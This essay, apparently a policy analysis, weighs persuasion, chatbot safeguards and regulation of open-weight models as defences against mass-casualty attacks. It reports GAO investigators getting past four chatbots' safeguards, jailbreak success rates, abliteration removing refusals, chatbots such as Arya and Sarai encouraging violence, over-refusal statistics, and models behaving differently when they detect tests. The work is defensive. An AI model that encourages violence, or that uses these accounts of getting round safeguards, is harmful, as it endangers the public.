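The Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, proposes deradicalization as an answer to Bostrom. He objects that Bostrom says little about who belongs to the apocalyptic residual, and he argues that its membership is not fixed. People become part of it through their experiences, so different experiences might prevent that.

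Ćirković is most interested in the experience of totalitarianism, by which he means both repressive government and the ideologies behind it. His example is Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, the authorities send her to a labour brigade, and she comes to despise humanity so much that she invites aliens to invade. Ćirković suggests that totalitarianism has also radicalized a significant fraction of the real residual. He wants governments to resist totalitarian movements and deradicalize the people those movements have damaged. He thinks someone who hates tyranny probably still has moral convictions that a persuader could appeal to.

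A novel is weak evidence about real attackers, and Ćirković calls for more research. Livelsberger and Bartkus lived in a democracy, as did the members of Aum Shinrikyo, although Ćirković might well call their cult's control over them totalitarian. He accepts that deradicalization may never reduce the residual to zero, but says it would still be "immensely helpful" in buying time. Bostrom expected little benefit even from halving the residual, and nothing in the record of exit programmes suggests that they could halve it.

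The more valuable part of Ćirković's argument is about Bostrom's main alternative, policing based on surveillance. He argues that if surveillance slowly makes a society totalitarian, it will radicalize more people and enlarge the group it was supposed to contain. He doesn't estimate the size of this effect, but it is a harm that calculations based on the number of attackers and attempts leave out.

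### Counter-narratives

Counter-narratives are messages meant to undermine the stories that extremists tell, for instance that a religious minority is plotting against everyone else. They can reach people who would never contact an exit programme. The most thorough assessment is *Counter‐narratives for the prevention of violent radicalisation* (Carthy, Doody and colleagues, 2020), a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration. It covers the 19 studies that met its standards, and the participants were mostly university and school students.

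In the 11 randomized trials whose results could be combined, counter-narratives reduced risk factors such as hostility toward another group by an average of 0.38 standard deviations. In the seven studies without a separate comparison group, the reduction was 0.05, which was not statistically significant. Some of the material had unwanted effects. Film and television clips of Muslims helping Americans made viewers see Muslims as less dangerous but attach more social stigma to them.

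Only three studies measured anything close to an intention to commit violence, and none found an effect. Even these only asked about opinions, which are far from a real plot. One asked Americans whether they supported military action in Muslim countries, and the other two asked people how much they agreed with extremist statements. Carthy and colleagues call this evidence discouraging but inconclusive, which seems fair.

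The Redirect Method is meant to reach a more relevant audience. Jigsaw, a Google company, and the firm Moonshot bought adverts that appeared when people searched for Islamic State propaganda and linked to videos that contradicted it. In an eight-week pilot, about 320,000 people watched some of the videos. In 2018 Todd Helmus and Kurt Klein of the RAND Corporation examined a later campaign and found that people clicked on its adverts about as often as on ordinary commercial ones, which is quite good for an unwelcome message. But they could not tell from the data what viewers believed or did afterwards, and there was no comparison group.

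### Conversations with an AI system

Unlike a prepared video, a language model can respond to the particular reasons a person has in mind, and an experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand suggested that this matters. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) questioned the common view that facts hardly ever change conspiracy believers' minds because, at some level, they want to believe.

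According to Nieman Lab, 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory talked to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo in two experiments. Each described a theory and the evidence for it, then rated how sure they were from 0 to 100. The model then tried to change their minds, except in a comparison group, where it chatted about something unrelated. Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the comparison group in one experiment and by 12.3 points more in the other, and the effect was still there two months later.

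The psychologist Robbie Sutton was less impressed. In Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, he compares a conspiracy theory to junk food, which leaves people hungry after they eat it. He thinks the longings that drew people to the theory remain, and most participants still believed it after talking to the chatbot.

The result has held up well. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, repeated the experiment with 2,193 people and varied the conversation to find out why it works. In their first study, belief fell from 80.5 to 69.6. It fell about as much when they told people in advance that the AI would try to persuade them, when they presented the exchange as a debate, and when they instructed the model to inform people without trying to persuade them. It fell by only 3.8 points when the model could not use facts and reasoned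 argument. This suggests that many believers respond to evidence, and had perhaps never met anyone who knew enough to answer them.

The same figures also support Sutton. Of the people who initially believed their theory, only 16.5 per cent finished on the disbelieving side of the scale in the first study and 23.1 per cent in the second. The average believer became somewhat less certain, which could help if someone is wavering about an attack, but most participants were still believers at the end.

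Two other experiments tested beliefs closer to extremism. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 Americans who believed at least one such theory. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, supported the work. A conversation with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered belief by 13.1 points compared with an unrelated chat, and about half of that reduction remained a month later. Telling people that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory lowered it much less. Among the 266 participants who had viewed Jews unfavourably, the conversation also raised their opinion of Jews by about 7 points out of 100. But it worked somewhat less well on the most antisemitic people, who are presumably the most likely to be dangerous.

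*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which people talked to a language model within days of two attacks, the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Little was known about either attacker, so the model had fewer facts to offer, and belief in conspiracies about the attacks fell by around 7 points. The Kirk experiment also measured support for political violence, which the conversations did not change. Support was already close to the bottom of the scale and had little room to fall, so the result is almost no evidence about people who do favour violence.

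Researchers have also tried using AI conversations to reduce ordinary political hostility. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) had Americans spend five minutes with a chatbot that played a typical supporter of the other party. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), an experiment with 527 people, suggests that the benefit depends heavily on how the dialogue is designed, and warns against treating AI as a "silver bullet".

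### From changed opinions to changed conduct

All of these experiments measured what people said about their beliefs or feelings, which is only loosely linked to whether they would carry out an attack. Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko, whose work Carthy and colleagues discuss, treat radical opinion and radical action as two separate pyramids, because most people with extreme opinions never do anything violent. If one believer in 10,000 would ever attack, a chatbot that talked half of all believers out of their beliefs entirely might have persuaded only people who would never have attacked.

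The best evidence on whether persuasion changes conduct concerns donations to charity. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first compared how well AI models and people changed opinions on British policy. The people included a group of elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had paid preparation, cash prizes and a free choice of topics. The AI still shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. Among participants who initially opposed the position being argued, 48 per cent supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with the various groups of humans.

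They then gave each participant a £1 bonus and had either an AI model or a professional fundraiser try to persuade them to donate some of it to Save the Children. The fundraisers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. So AI can change what people do as well as what they say. But it is much easier to give part of an unexpected pound to help children, which most people already approve of, than to give up a plan held for months and perhaps the friends who share it.

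The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation about policy, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. About four and a half months after the appeal for donations, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. This may matter little for a suicidal attacker in a crisis, who may need only to get through the week. But somebody who spends a year preparing an attack has time to recover his certainty, unless the conversations continue.

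### Speaking to someone at the moment he asks

A commercial AI service can try to dissuade someone directly even when nobody knows who he is, because he may describe his plan to it before any relative or police officer hears of it. The three attackers of 2025 all had some contact with a chatbot. Whatever they asked, the reply was a chance to address them directly that teachers and people issuing public warnings would not have had.

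A refusal now often consists of a sentence or two, sometimes with a crisis line number. A model could also ask what has happened, correct a false belief about the intended victims, or urge the user to call a particular friend, though it might not have long to do so. *Just the Facts* found that a single tailored message kept about 79 per cent of the effect of a full conversation. This is mildly encouraging, but the researchers paid people to read those messages.

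A chatbot could also refer the person to somebody better placed to help. An article from GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes early work on chatbots that steer people at risk toward offline support. It warns that software for spotting such people often flags harmless ones. These mistakes are serious when they lead to a call to the police, but less so when they lead to a kind reply, because a harmless user, such as a novelist, loses only a few seconds and is perhaps annoyed.

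The family may be a better audience than the radicalized person. Another GNET article describes CAPRI, a service for families who fear that a relative is becoming radicalized, where educators and psychologists help them start talking again. CAPRI has added a chatbot that draws on the requests the service has handled since 2015. Worried relatives want the conversation, so working with them avoids the hardest part of the problem, which is engaging someone who may not want to talk.

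A would-be attacker can always end the conversation. Rabb and colleagues call engagement a central challenge, since a chatbot can correct only people who are willing to talk to it. In the policy experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, the median conversation lasted 14 minutes, a length they admit would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. Someone who wants instructions can ignore the advice, try a rival service, or run an open-weight model that isn't built to give such advice.

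Suppose, using invented numbers, that six of ten people planning an attack reveal it to a chatbot that tries to dissuade them. Three of the six keep reading, and one of those three gives up. That would prevent one attack in ten with very little effort and without anyone having to identify the person. The one who gives up would most likely be someone who already had doubts. As with exit programmes, the people who stay to listen are not representative of everyone who needs to be dissuaded.

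### Chatbots that make it worse

A chatbot that can talk a person out of violence can presumably talk them into it as well, because nothing in the technique favours peaceful conclusions. In the policy experiments, the number of factual claims a persuader made predicted success better than the number of accurate ones, and listeners mostly could not tell which claims were accurate.

Several specialists in threat assessment, who try to judge whether a particular person is about to become violent, told Mother Jones that chatbots seemed to have sped up violent thinking and planning in a number of high-risk cases. One, Steve Crimando, said the effects were making people "much more vulnerable, in my sense, to violence". They think this happens because a chatbot's human-like company is psychologically powerful and can reinforce a delusion. It can also encourage a wish for fame, as when ChatGPT wrote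 the future Tumbler Ridge attacker a story in which a young killer became an online "legend".

In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle, intending to kill the Queen. He had confided in a chatbot named Sarai, which he regarded as his partner and an angel he would rejoin after death. According to GNET, Sarai allegedly indulged his fantasy that he was an assassin from *Star Wars*. A friend might have argued with him or called a doctor. Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws for the government, thought this was the only case in which a chatbot appeared to have discussed planning an attack. However, GNET reports a growing list of extremists who have conversed with AI.

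Cases like these can't show that the chatbot caused the violence. Chail was mentally ill, and people in his state acted on delusions long before chatbots existed. The specialists also see only the users who became alarming, because nobody refers a user for assessment after a chatbot has calmed them. The concern is plausible and comes from people who know the work, but nobody has yet measured whether chatbots do more to encourage violence or to calm people.

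The choice of chatbot seems to make a big difference. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue with support from AISI, tested chatbots and AI companions in conversations about extremist ideas. The model's design affected risk more than the user's prompts did, and one chatbot, Gab.ai's Arya, gave the vast majority of the high-risk answers. *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* quotes Arya telling a user who feared crime by migrants to "Arm your household now". In another test, a user argued for ten exchanges that feminism harms men, and Nomi, a companion chatbot, then said it would no longer defend feminism.

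Companies that are willing to take care can make their products much less dangerous by design, but a determined individual can choose a chatbot that agrees with him, or keep pressing until a more reluctant one gives way. Mainstream products have failed too. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that DeepSeek signed off with "Happy (and safe) shooting!" in a test of ten popular chatbots by researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN, who posed as users interested in violence.

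A shared test might at least let developers compare their models. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes a benchmark that the organization is building with the Christchurch Call Foundation. The benchmark uses simulated conversations in which someone glorifies a terrorist attack or argues that a grievance justifies violence, and a panel of experts checks the scenarios. It can show whether a chatbot encourages violence or argues against it, but not whether its arguments would dissuade someone who means to kill.

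## Safeguards inside AI services and checks on who may use them

An AI provider's safeguards can stop an attacker who has rejected every argument against violence, because the provider can refuse to help him without changing what he wants. Suppose a man who wants to start an epidemic asks a commercial chatbot how to grow a dangerous bacterium, and a microbiologist working on a vaccine asks it almost the same question. The provider wants to stop him without stopping her, but at first it sees only two similar messages.

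### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Long before either of them types anything, the developer can leave texts about dangerous subjects out of the data the model learns from. If this works, the man gets a poor answer because the model can't produce a good one. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as promising. It may work better against complex harms, such as help with developing a weapon, than against simple ones, such as offensive language. But the datasets are so large that developers can't be sure they have found every dangerous text.

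For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered texts related to biological weapons out of the training data of several language models. The models largely resisted later attempts to teach them the subject, but they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. A chatbot that can search the web might therefore find and use much of what its developer filtered out.

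This layer also hampers the microbiologist, who needs to know many of the same things about the bacterium as the man does. Proving that she is honest won't get her the missing knowledge, because the model doesn't have it. The overlap is even wider in computer security. Bengio and colleagues point out that strong coding skills are very valuable to ordinary users but could also help with a cyberattack, so a developer has good commercial reasons to keep those skills in the model.

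### Training the model to refuse

If the model does know the answer, its training should make it refuse to disclose it. Usually, people rate a model's answers, and the developer trains it to produce more like the ones rated highly. Developers also test their own models with requests designed to get round the safeguards, then train the models to refuse those too. This gives the model a strong tendency to refuse, but a request that differs enough from the ones in its training may still succeed.

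Bengio and colleagues cite a study that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models' safeguards. The success rates that developers report have fallen slightly over time, but attackers with ten tries still succeeded about half the time against models released up to July 2025. If every try had the same chance of success, that chance would be about 7 per cent, and someone who made 50 tries would succeed 97 per cent of the time. This calculation probably exaggerates the danger, because some requests fail however often a person repeats them, but a model that refuses 93 per cent of harmful requests may still not stop a persistent attacker.

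The microbiologist may have the opposite problem, over-refusal, in which the model declines a harmless request. Scale AI's *Fortress* measures this by pairing each of more than 1,000 harmful requests written by experts with a harmless counterpart. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe.

Over-refusal affects scientists, though how often is unclear. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports that a leading AI model refused two of five legitimate research plans, both of which involved switching off a gene to study cancer. Five plans are far too few to establish a rate, and the comparison was meant to show the merits of a rival screening tool, which refused none. Over-refusal also affects research on safeguards. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) used an AI model to judge whether attacks on another model had succeeded, and it refused to assess 240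 of 8,003 responses. Counting those refusals as failed attacks would have made the safeguards look 7 to 9 percentage points better than they were.

### Classifiers on the way in and out

Many providers add classifiers, separate programs that scan a conversation for dangerous content. An input classifier checks the man's message before the chatbot answers it, and an output classifier checks the answer before he sees it. The output check is especially useful because, even if he makes his question look innocent, an answer that helps him still has to contain the dangerous information.

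A good classifier can make a large difference. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* found that adding a separate guard model to an undefended model cut the success rate of one class of attacks from 74 per cent to 3 per cent. Of the six other safeguards tested, five made no clear difference and the sixth lowered the rate only to 65 per cent. The number of safeguards a company lists is therefore a poor guide to how much protection they provide.

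In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tried 10,000 machine-written attacks on one of the company's models. The attacks succeeded 86 per cent of the time without classifiers and 4.4 per cent of the time with them. The classifiers also blocked an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary conversations and made the model about 24 per cent more expensive to run. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a protected model. Of the 339 people who took part, four got past all eight levels within about a week.

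Blocking an extra 0.38 per cent of conversations is tolerable for most people, but the blocks are not spread evenly. A teacher planning lessons may never notice the classifiers, while a microbiologist who asks about dangerous bacteria every day could be blocked often.

### Limits on accounts

A provider that has blocked the man several times can slow his account down, take away some of its features or close it. This helps mainly by limiting how many times he can try. If each try has a 7 per cent chance of success and the provider closes his account after three, his chance of getting an answer is about 20 per cent. He can open another account, but he may need a new phone number and payment card, and he risks leaving a trail.

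But dangerous users are so rare that most people whose messages trip a filter are harmless. Suppose users send a billion messages a day, and 100 of them come from people planning an attack. A classifier catches 99 of the 100 but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest. It would flag about a million harmless messages a day, and only one flag in 10,000 would be correct. If the provider closed an account at the first flag, it would lock out a huge number of students, novelists and scientists, some of whom need the service for their work. If it waits for a clear pattern, it gives the man more tries. (Whether the provider should also report him to the police is a separate question.)

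### Trusted access

All these layers try to infer the man's purpose from what he types. Kevin Walsh of the US Government Accountability Office said in an agency video interview that working out the motive behind a question is "currently beyond this technology", according to FedScoop. Under trusted access, the provider checks the user as well as the message, and gives its most dangerous capabilities only to people whose identity and purpose it has approved. The microbiologist could then get a full answer, while the man would get the restricted version that everyone else uses.

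In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its own safety framework. Its September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI said it planned to widen access and loosen the cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities at first.

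The company had tried milder versions before. In February 2026, its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* invited security professionals to verify their identity and let businesses request access for a whole team. In biology, its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a less restricted model for vetted customers in fields such as biodefence, though these customers still could not get the details most useful for making a weapon.

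Trusted access could greatly reduce the number of people able to misuse a model. If a billion people use the public version and a million pass the checks, access is restricted a thousandfold, which Yoshua Bengio thought would lower the risk by almost as much. The calculation assumes that those million are no more likely than anyone else to plan an attack. That is probably true on average, but the checks would also have let in Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters. His job and employer would have qualified him, and he had a legitimate reason to ask about anthrax. An attacker might also steal an approved person's account or persuade that person to ask on his behalf.

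Checks on users mainly burden people who have good purposes but can't easily prove them. A university microbiologist has an employer who will vouch for her, but a student, an independent security researcher or a scientist at a small institute in a poor country may not, and could get weaker tools than a better-connected rival. Users also have to give a company more personal information, which some will refuse to do for legitimate reasons.

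### Four services tested without warning

In spring 2026 the GAO tested how well the safeguards on ordinary accounts withstand repeated attempts to get around them. It published the results on 18 November in *Artificial Intelligence*, report GAO-27-108814. According to MeriTalk, the investigators used survey and web traffic data to choose four of the most popular services: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They did not tell the companies about the tests.

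The testers randomly assigned two services to each of two scenarios, an attack with an explosive device intended to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid intended to cause economic harm. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that they ran the test once on each service.

The requests triggered safeguards on all four services, but the investigators got past them on each one. Each service produced usable information in less than 12 hours, although the GAO cautions that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. The investigators then checked the plans, as far as they safely could, through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. They judged the plans largely viable, despite some mistakes.

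Most of the safeguards that went beyond refusing came too late. One company suspended an account after the testing was over. IBTimes UK reports that two others removed parts of the chat histories, though the auditors couldn't tell whether this was a safeguard or a fault. Removing an answer does little to stop someone who has already read and copied it.

One company's figures show how a safeguard can work most of the time and still fail. Its representatives told the GAO that its model had refused about a third of the investigators' prompts, given harmless answers to another third, and steered the rest towards something less harmful. Walsh agreed that this almost showed off the safeguards, but pointed out that the investigators had still got what they were after. The company's count of prompts doesn't measure the only thing an attacker cares about, which is whether he ends up with the information.

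### What the tests leave open

The GAO accepts that four trials are too few for statistical conclusions. Readers also cannot use them to rank the services, because the two scenarios may have differed in difficulty and the GAO does not identify which service produced which result. A service that failed its only test might fail almost every time or only occasionally.

The tests also do not measure uplift because, as Anthropic objected, they did not compare the services with an ordinary internet search. The GAO says on its website that the services used existing information to produce viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". That may well be right, but the tests cannot show it without such a comparison.

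MeriTalk reports that the investigators assembled the plans from the services' answers, outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate what ChatGPT had supplied from what the investigators had added. A disturbed person acting alone would not have a team of federal auditors to find and fill gaps in a plan. The tests are good evidence that persistent people can get past safeguards, but weak evidence about how far an unskilled attacker would get afterwards.

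The versions tested were also fairly old when the results came out. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists them as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026), said the company had made "considerable safety improvements" since then. OpenAI told the GAO that three of ChatGPT's responses had fallen short of its policies, and that GPT-6 Astra had refused the prompts behind them. If those three were among the 325 responses OpenAI is known to have reviewed, ChatGPT followed the company's policies in about 99 per cent of them. The GAO still maintains that ChatGPT provided information that someone could use in an attack.

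### How the companies replied

Anthropic told the GAO that it uses several layers of safeguards because it designs them "on the assumption that any single protection can be defeated". In a letter quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, it also asked for more detail so it could reproduce the results and fix the weaknesses.

Google said the tests had involved earlier models and pointed to its policy against using Gemini to enable dangerous activities, which it expects users to follow, according to FedScoop. Expecting users to comply relies on persuasion. A rule that users have agreed to may influence a careless or hesitant person, but a determined individual has already decided to break more serious rules.

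SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, replied that it moderates some accounts less strictly than others, and that it considers paid American accounts, like those the investigators used, lower risk than free or foreign ones. This resembles trusted access, but without a real check on the user. Someone planning a massacre can easily afford a month's subscription, and most would-be attackers in the United States presumably have the payment card it requires. The company may still be right that paying customers cause less trouble on average.

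### Why leaky layers can still help

Safeguards do not have to be perfect to prevent harm. Suppose that, for a single harmful request, trained refusal fails one time in five and the input and output classifiers each fail one time in ten. If these failures are independent, meaning that one tells you nothing about the others, the chance that the request gets past all three is:

1/5 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/500

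Three fairly ordinary layers would therefore stop 99.8 per cent of such requests. Engineers call this approach defence in depth and often picture it as slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice can cover a hole in another.

However, a request that gets past the model may get past the classifiers for the same reason, especially if their developers trained them on similar examples. If 5 per cent of the man's wordings get past all three layers, that is 25 times as many as the multiplication predicts. Bengio and colleagues also warn that a sophisticated attacker can design an attack to break each layer in turn.

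Retrying puts the provider at a disadvantage, because the man needs to succeed only once. The table shows his chance of at least one success if he changes the wording each time and every try is equally likely to work.

| Number of tries | Layers fail independently (0.2% per try) | Layers share a blind spot (5% per try) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 5% |
| 10 | 2% | 40% |
| 50 | 10% | 92% |
| 300 | 45% | over 99.9% |

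With layers as good as those in the middle column, someone who gave up after ten tries would almost always fail, but someone who made 300 would have nearly an even chance of succeeding. The real chance could be higher, because people learn from each refusal and can reuse a wording that works. It could also be lower for someone who needs many different answers over several weeks, since each message gives the provider another chance to notice them and close their account. If the provider closed each account after ten tries, they would need 30 accounts to make 300.

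Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that developers have made progress in layering safeguards, but attackers still succeed at a fairly high rate. They also find that testing before release has become less reliable, partly because models more often behave differently when they detect a test. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports a newer finding by the company Gray Swan that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

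### Changing supplier

A blocked attacker can also take his request to another company. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study by the nonprofit FAR.AI, found that the cost of getting past leading models' safeguards varied more than a hundredfold between companies. Suppose one provider lets through 0.2 per cent of an attacker's requests and another lets through 5 per cent. Fifty tries with the first would give him about a 10 per cent chance of getting an answer, and 50 with the second would give him about a 92 per cent chance. Even if the first provider cut its rate to zero, he would still succeed almost as often, provided he knew to try the second.

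This is displacement, the same problem that limited action against the booter websites. The careful provider's safeguards still help, because some people will not think of trying elsewhere, and the service with weaker safeguards may be less capable, so the man might get a worse answer. If only one company's model can do what he needs, its safeguards matter a great deal until rivals catch up. But the public's protection depends largely on whichever service has the weakest safeguards among those capable enough for the job, and no provider can fix that alone. A would-be attacker who runs an open-weight model on his own computer avoids the providers altogether.

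### The same people may defeat both

Safeguards, like persuasion, work best on people who are not very committed to causing harm. A student who asks about a poison in a fit of anger may accept a refusal as readily as advice, while someone who has planned an attack for a year is likely to resist both.

How much persuasion and safeguards achieve together depends on whether they stop the same people. Suppose persuasion alone would stop six of ten would-be attackers, and safeguards alone would also stop six. If the two worked independently, safeguards would stop 60 per cent of the four whom persuasion missed, leaving 1.6 on average. If the same four people resist both, all four remain even after safeguards are added.

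Safeguards probably stop some of the people whom persuasion does not, because people resist the two for different reasons. Persuasion fails when someone is sure of his cause or doesn't care about the victims, while safeguards fail when he is patient and skilful enough to get round them. A man in a psychotic episode may be impossible to argue with but too disorganized to spend 12 hours rewording his requests. Ivins was patient and highly trained, but he already knew enough about anthrax to need little help from a chatbot. Safeguards are therefore most useful against people with a strong motive and little skill, the people Dario Amodei fears AI could turn into capable attackers.

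That advantage lasts only as long as getting past the safeguards takes more skill than these people have. In spring 2026 it apparently took little skill, since the GAO's investigators used common techniques. Making it harder would help a lot even if experts could still do it, because there are far fewer experts and most of them do not want to kill anyone.

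## Making every developer comply, including those who publish model weights

An AI company can't stop an attacker it has blocked from turning to a rival, but a government can regulate the rival too. A law about powerful models has to influence only the organizations that can build them, while moral education and public warnings have to influence billions of possible users. Several American laws cover models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models have passed that threshold, and analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

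Developers are also easier to influence than a person set on mass murder. A company has an address, a bank account and employees who can testify against it. Its owners want it to stay in business, and its lawyers will take the threat of a fine seriously.

### One developer can supply every attacker

Laws binding developers, like campaigns to persuade individuals, must reach everyone to prevent all misuse, and missing one developer can be worse than missing one would-be attacker. A campaign that persuades 19 of 20 would-be attackers leaves one, but if a law binds 19 of 20 developers and the last publishes an equally capable model without working safeguards, all 20 attackers can use it. Binding the other 19 still helps if the last developer's model is worse or comes out later, or if some attackers never hear of it.

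A dangerous release can happen even if every developer means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take a step that affects everybody, and each acts on his own judgement. Each member estimates the step's value with some error. The step goes ahead whenever the highest estimate is above zero, even if the average is far below, so the group acts more often than it should. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, links this to the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder may well have paid too much, since everybody else thought the item was worth less.

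Suppose ten developers each have a model whose release would do more harm than good, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one releases its model is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 per cent. With 30 developers it is 96 per cent. If the ten agreed to follow the majority, a release would require at least six to make the same mistake, which has a chance of about one in 7,000. Real developers read the same research and run similar tests, so they tend to make the same mistakes. That makes a release by at least one developer less likely than in this calculation, but it also makes a majority vote less reliable.

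Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" that would discourage people from acting alone. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support the principle, and quotes their own concession on this point. Plenty of discoveries and reforms began with someone who ignored the majority. The objection is serious for ideas and political dissent. It is weaker for model weights, because people can refute a bad idea after publication, but nobody can undo the release of a dangerous model. Still, giving every developer a veto would go too far. If each of ten developers independently had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous, requiring unanimous agreement would block about 65 per cent of safe releases.

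A law can reduce the danger by making each developer more careful. If it cut the chance of a wrong release from 10 per cent to 1 per cent for all ten developers, the chance that at least one would make one would fall from 65 to about 10 per cent. If one developer stayed outside the law and kept its 10 per cent chance, the overall chance would be 18 per cent. If that developer published everything it made as a matter of policy, a wrong release would be certain, however careful the other nine were.

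### Why nobody can recall published weights

A provider can filter answers and close accounts only because every request passes through its systems. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer who publishes the weights permanently gives up these options and the ability to withdraw the model. The published model keeps its refusal training, but anyone who has the weights can retrain or edit the model until it stops refusing. A family of methods known as abliteration suppresses the internal pattern that leads the model to refuse and leaves most of its other abilities intact.

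Researchers have tried to make this harder by training a finished model to "unlearn" a dangerous subject. Bengio and colleagues report that others have reversed such unlearning by retraining the model on fewer than 100 examples. A developer who finds a serious danger after release can publish a safer version, but an attacker has no reason to switch to it.

In July 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published tests of GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai that was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but none of ten tasks that involved turning known software flaws into working attacks. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did, though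 CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. Z.ai's refusal training was in place during all these tests, and an attacker could remove it.

Hardware is still something of an obstacle. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips that few people own, so most attackers would have to rent such machines, which leaves a payment record. But the obstacle is temporary. A finding from August 2025, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best AI of a year or less before. (Epoch AI is a research organization that tracks the technology's progress.)

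### How far open models lag behind

The best closed models are still ahead of the best open ones, by some number of months.

| Measured by | Published | Ability | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
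| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The figures differ partly because the testers use different tasks. Public tests may also make the lag look too short, since developers can tune their models to them. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap was almost twice as large on private tests. If that applied to Epoch AI's general figure, the real lag would be closer to eight months than four. The analysis also notes that private tests might exaggerate the lag, because testers often use open models through outside hosting companies that may run them badly.

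GLM-5.2 shows how impressions of a model can mislead. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that the model had impressed Silicon Valley by matching the agentic abilities of Opus 4.8, a recent closed model from Anthropic. But GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI wrote and never published.

AISI describes the lag as a window in which defenders with access to the most capable closed models can prepare before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. With a lag of six or seven months, open models would reach that level in October or November, although AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether they would make the same jump.

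Half a year is long enough to repair software, but the repair also has to reach users. On 29 October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet gone out to users. Publishing a fix before users receive it can therefore show attackers where the flaw is.

The same lag would allow much less preparation in biology, because building a vaccine factory or a stockpile takes years. The lag may also be different there, since AISI measured only cyber skills. It exists only because open developers have smaller budgets and started later, and it could disappear overnight if someone stole a leading company's weights and published them.

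### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

If a model has never learned how to make a pathogen more dangerous, an attacker gains little by removing its refusals. Filtering this information out of the training data is therefore more valuable for open models than for closed ones, which have other protections.

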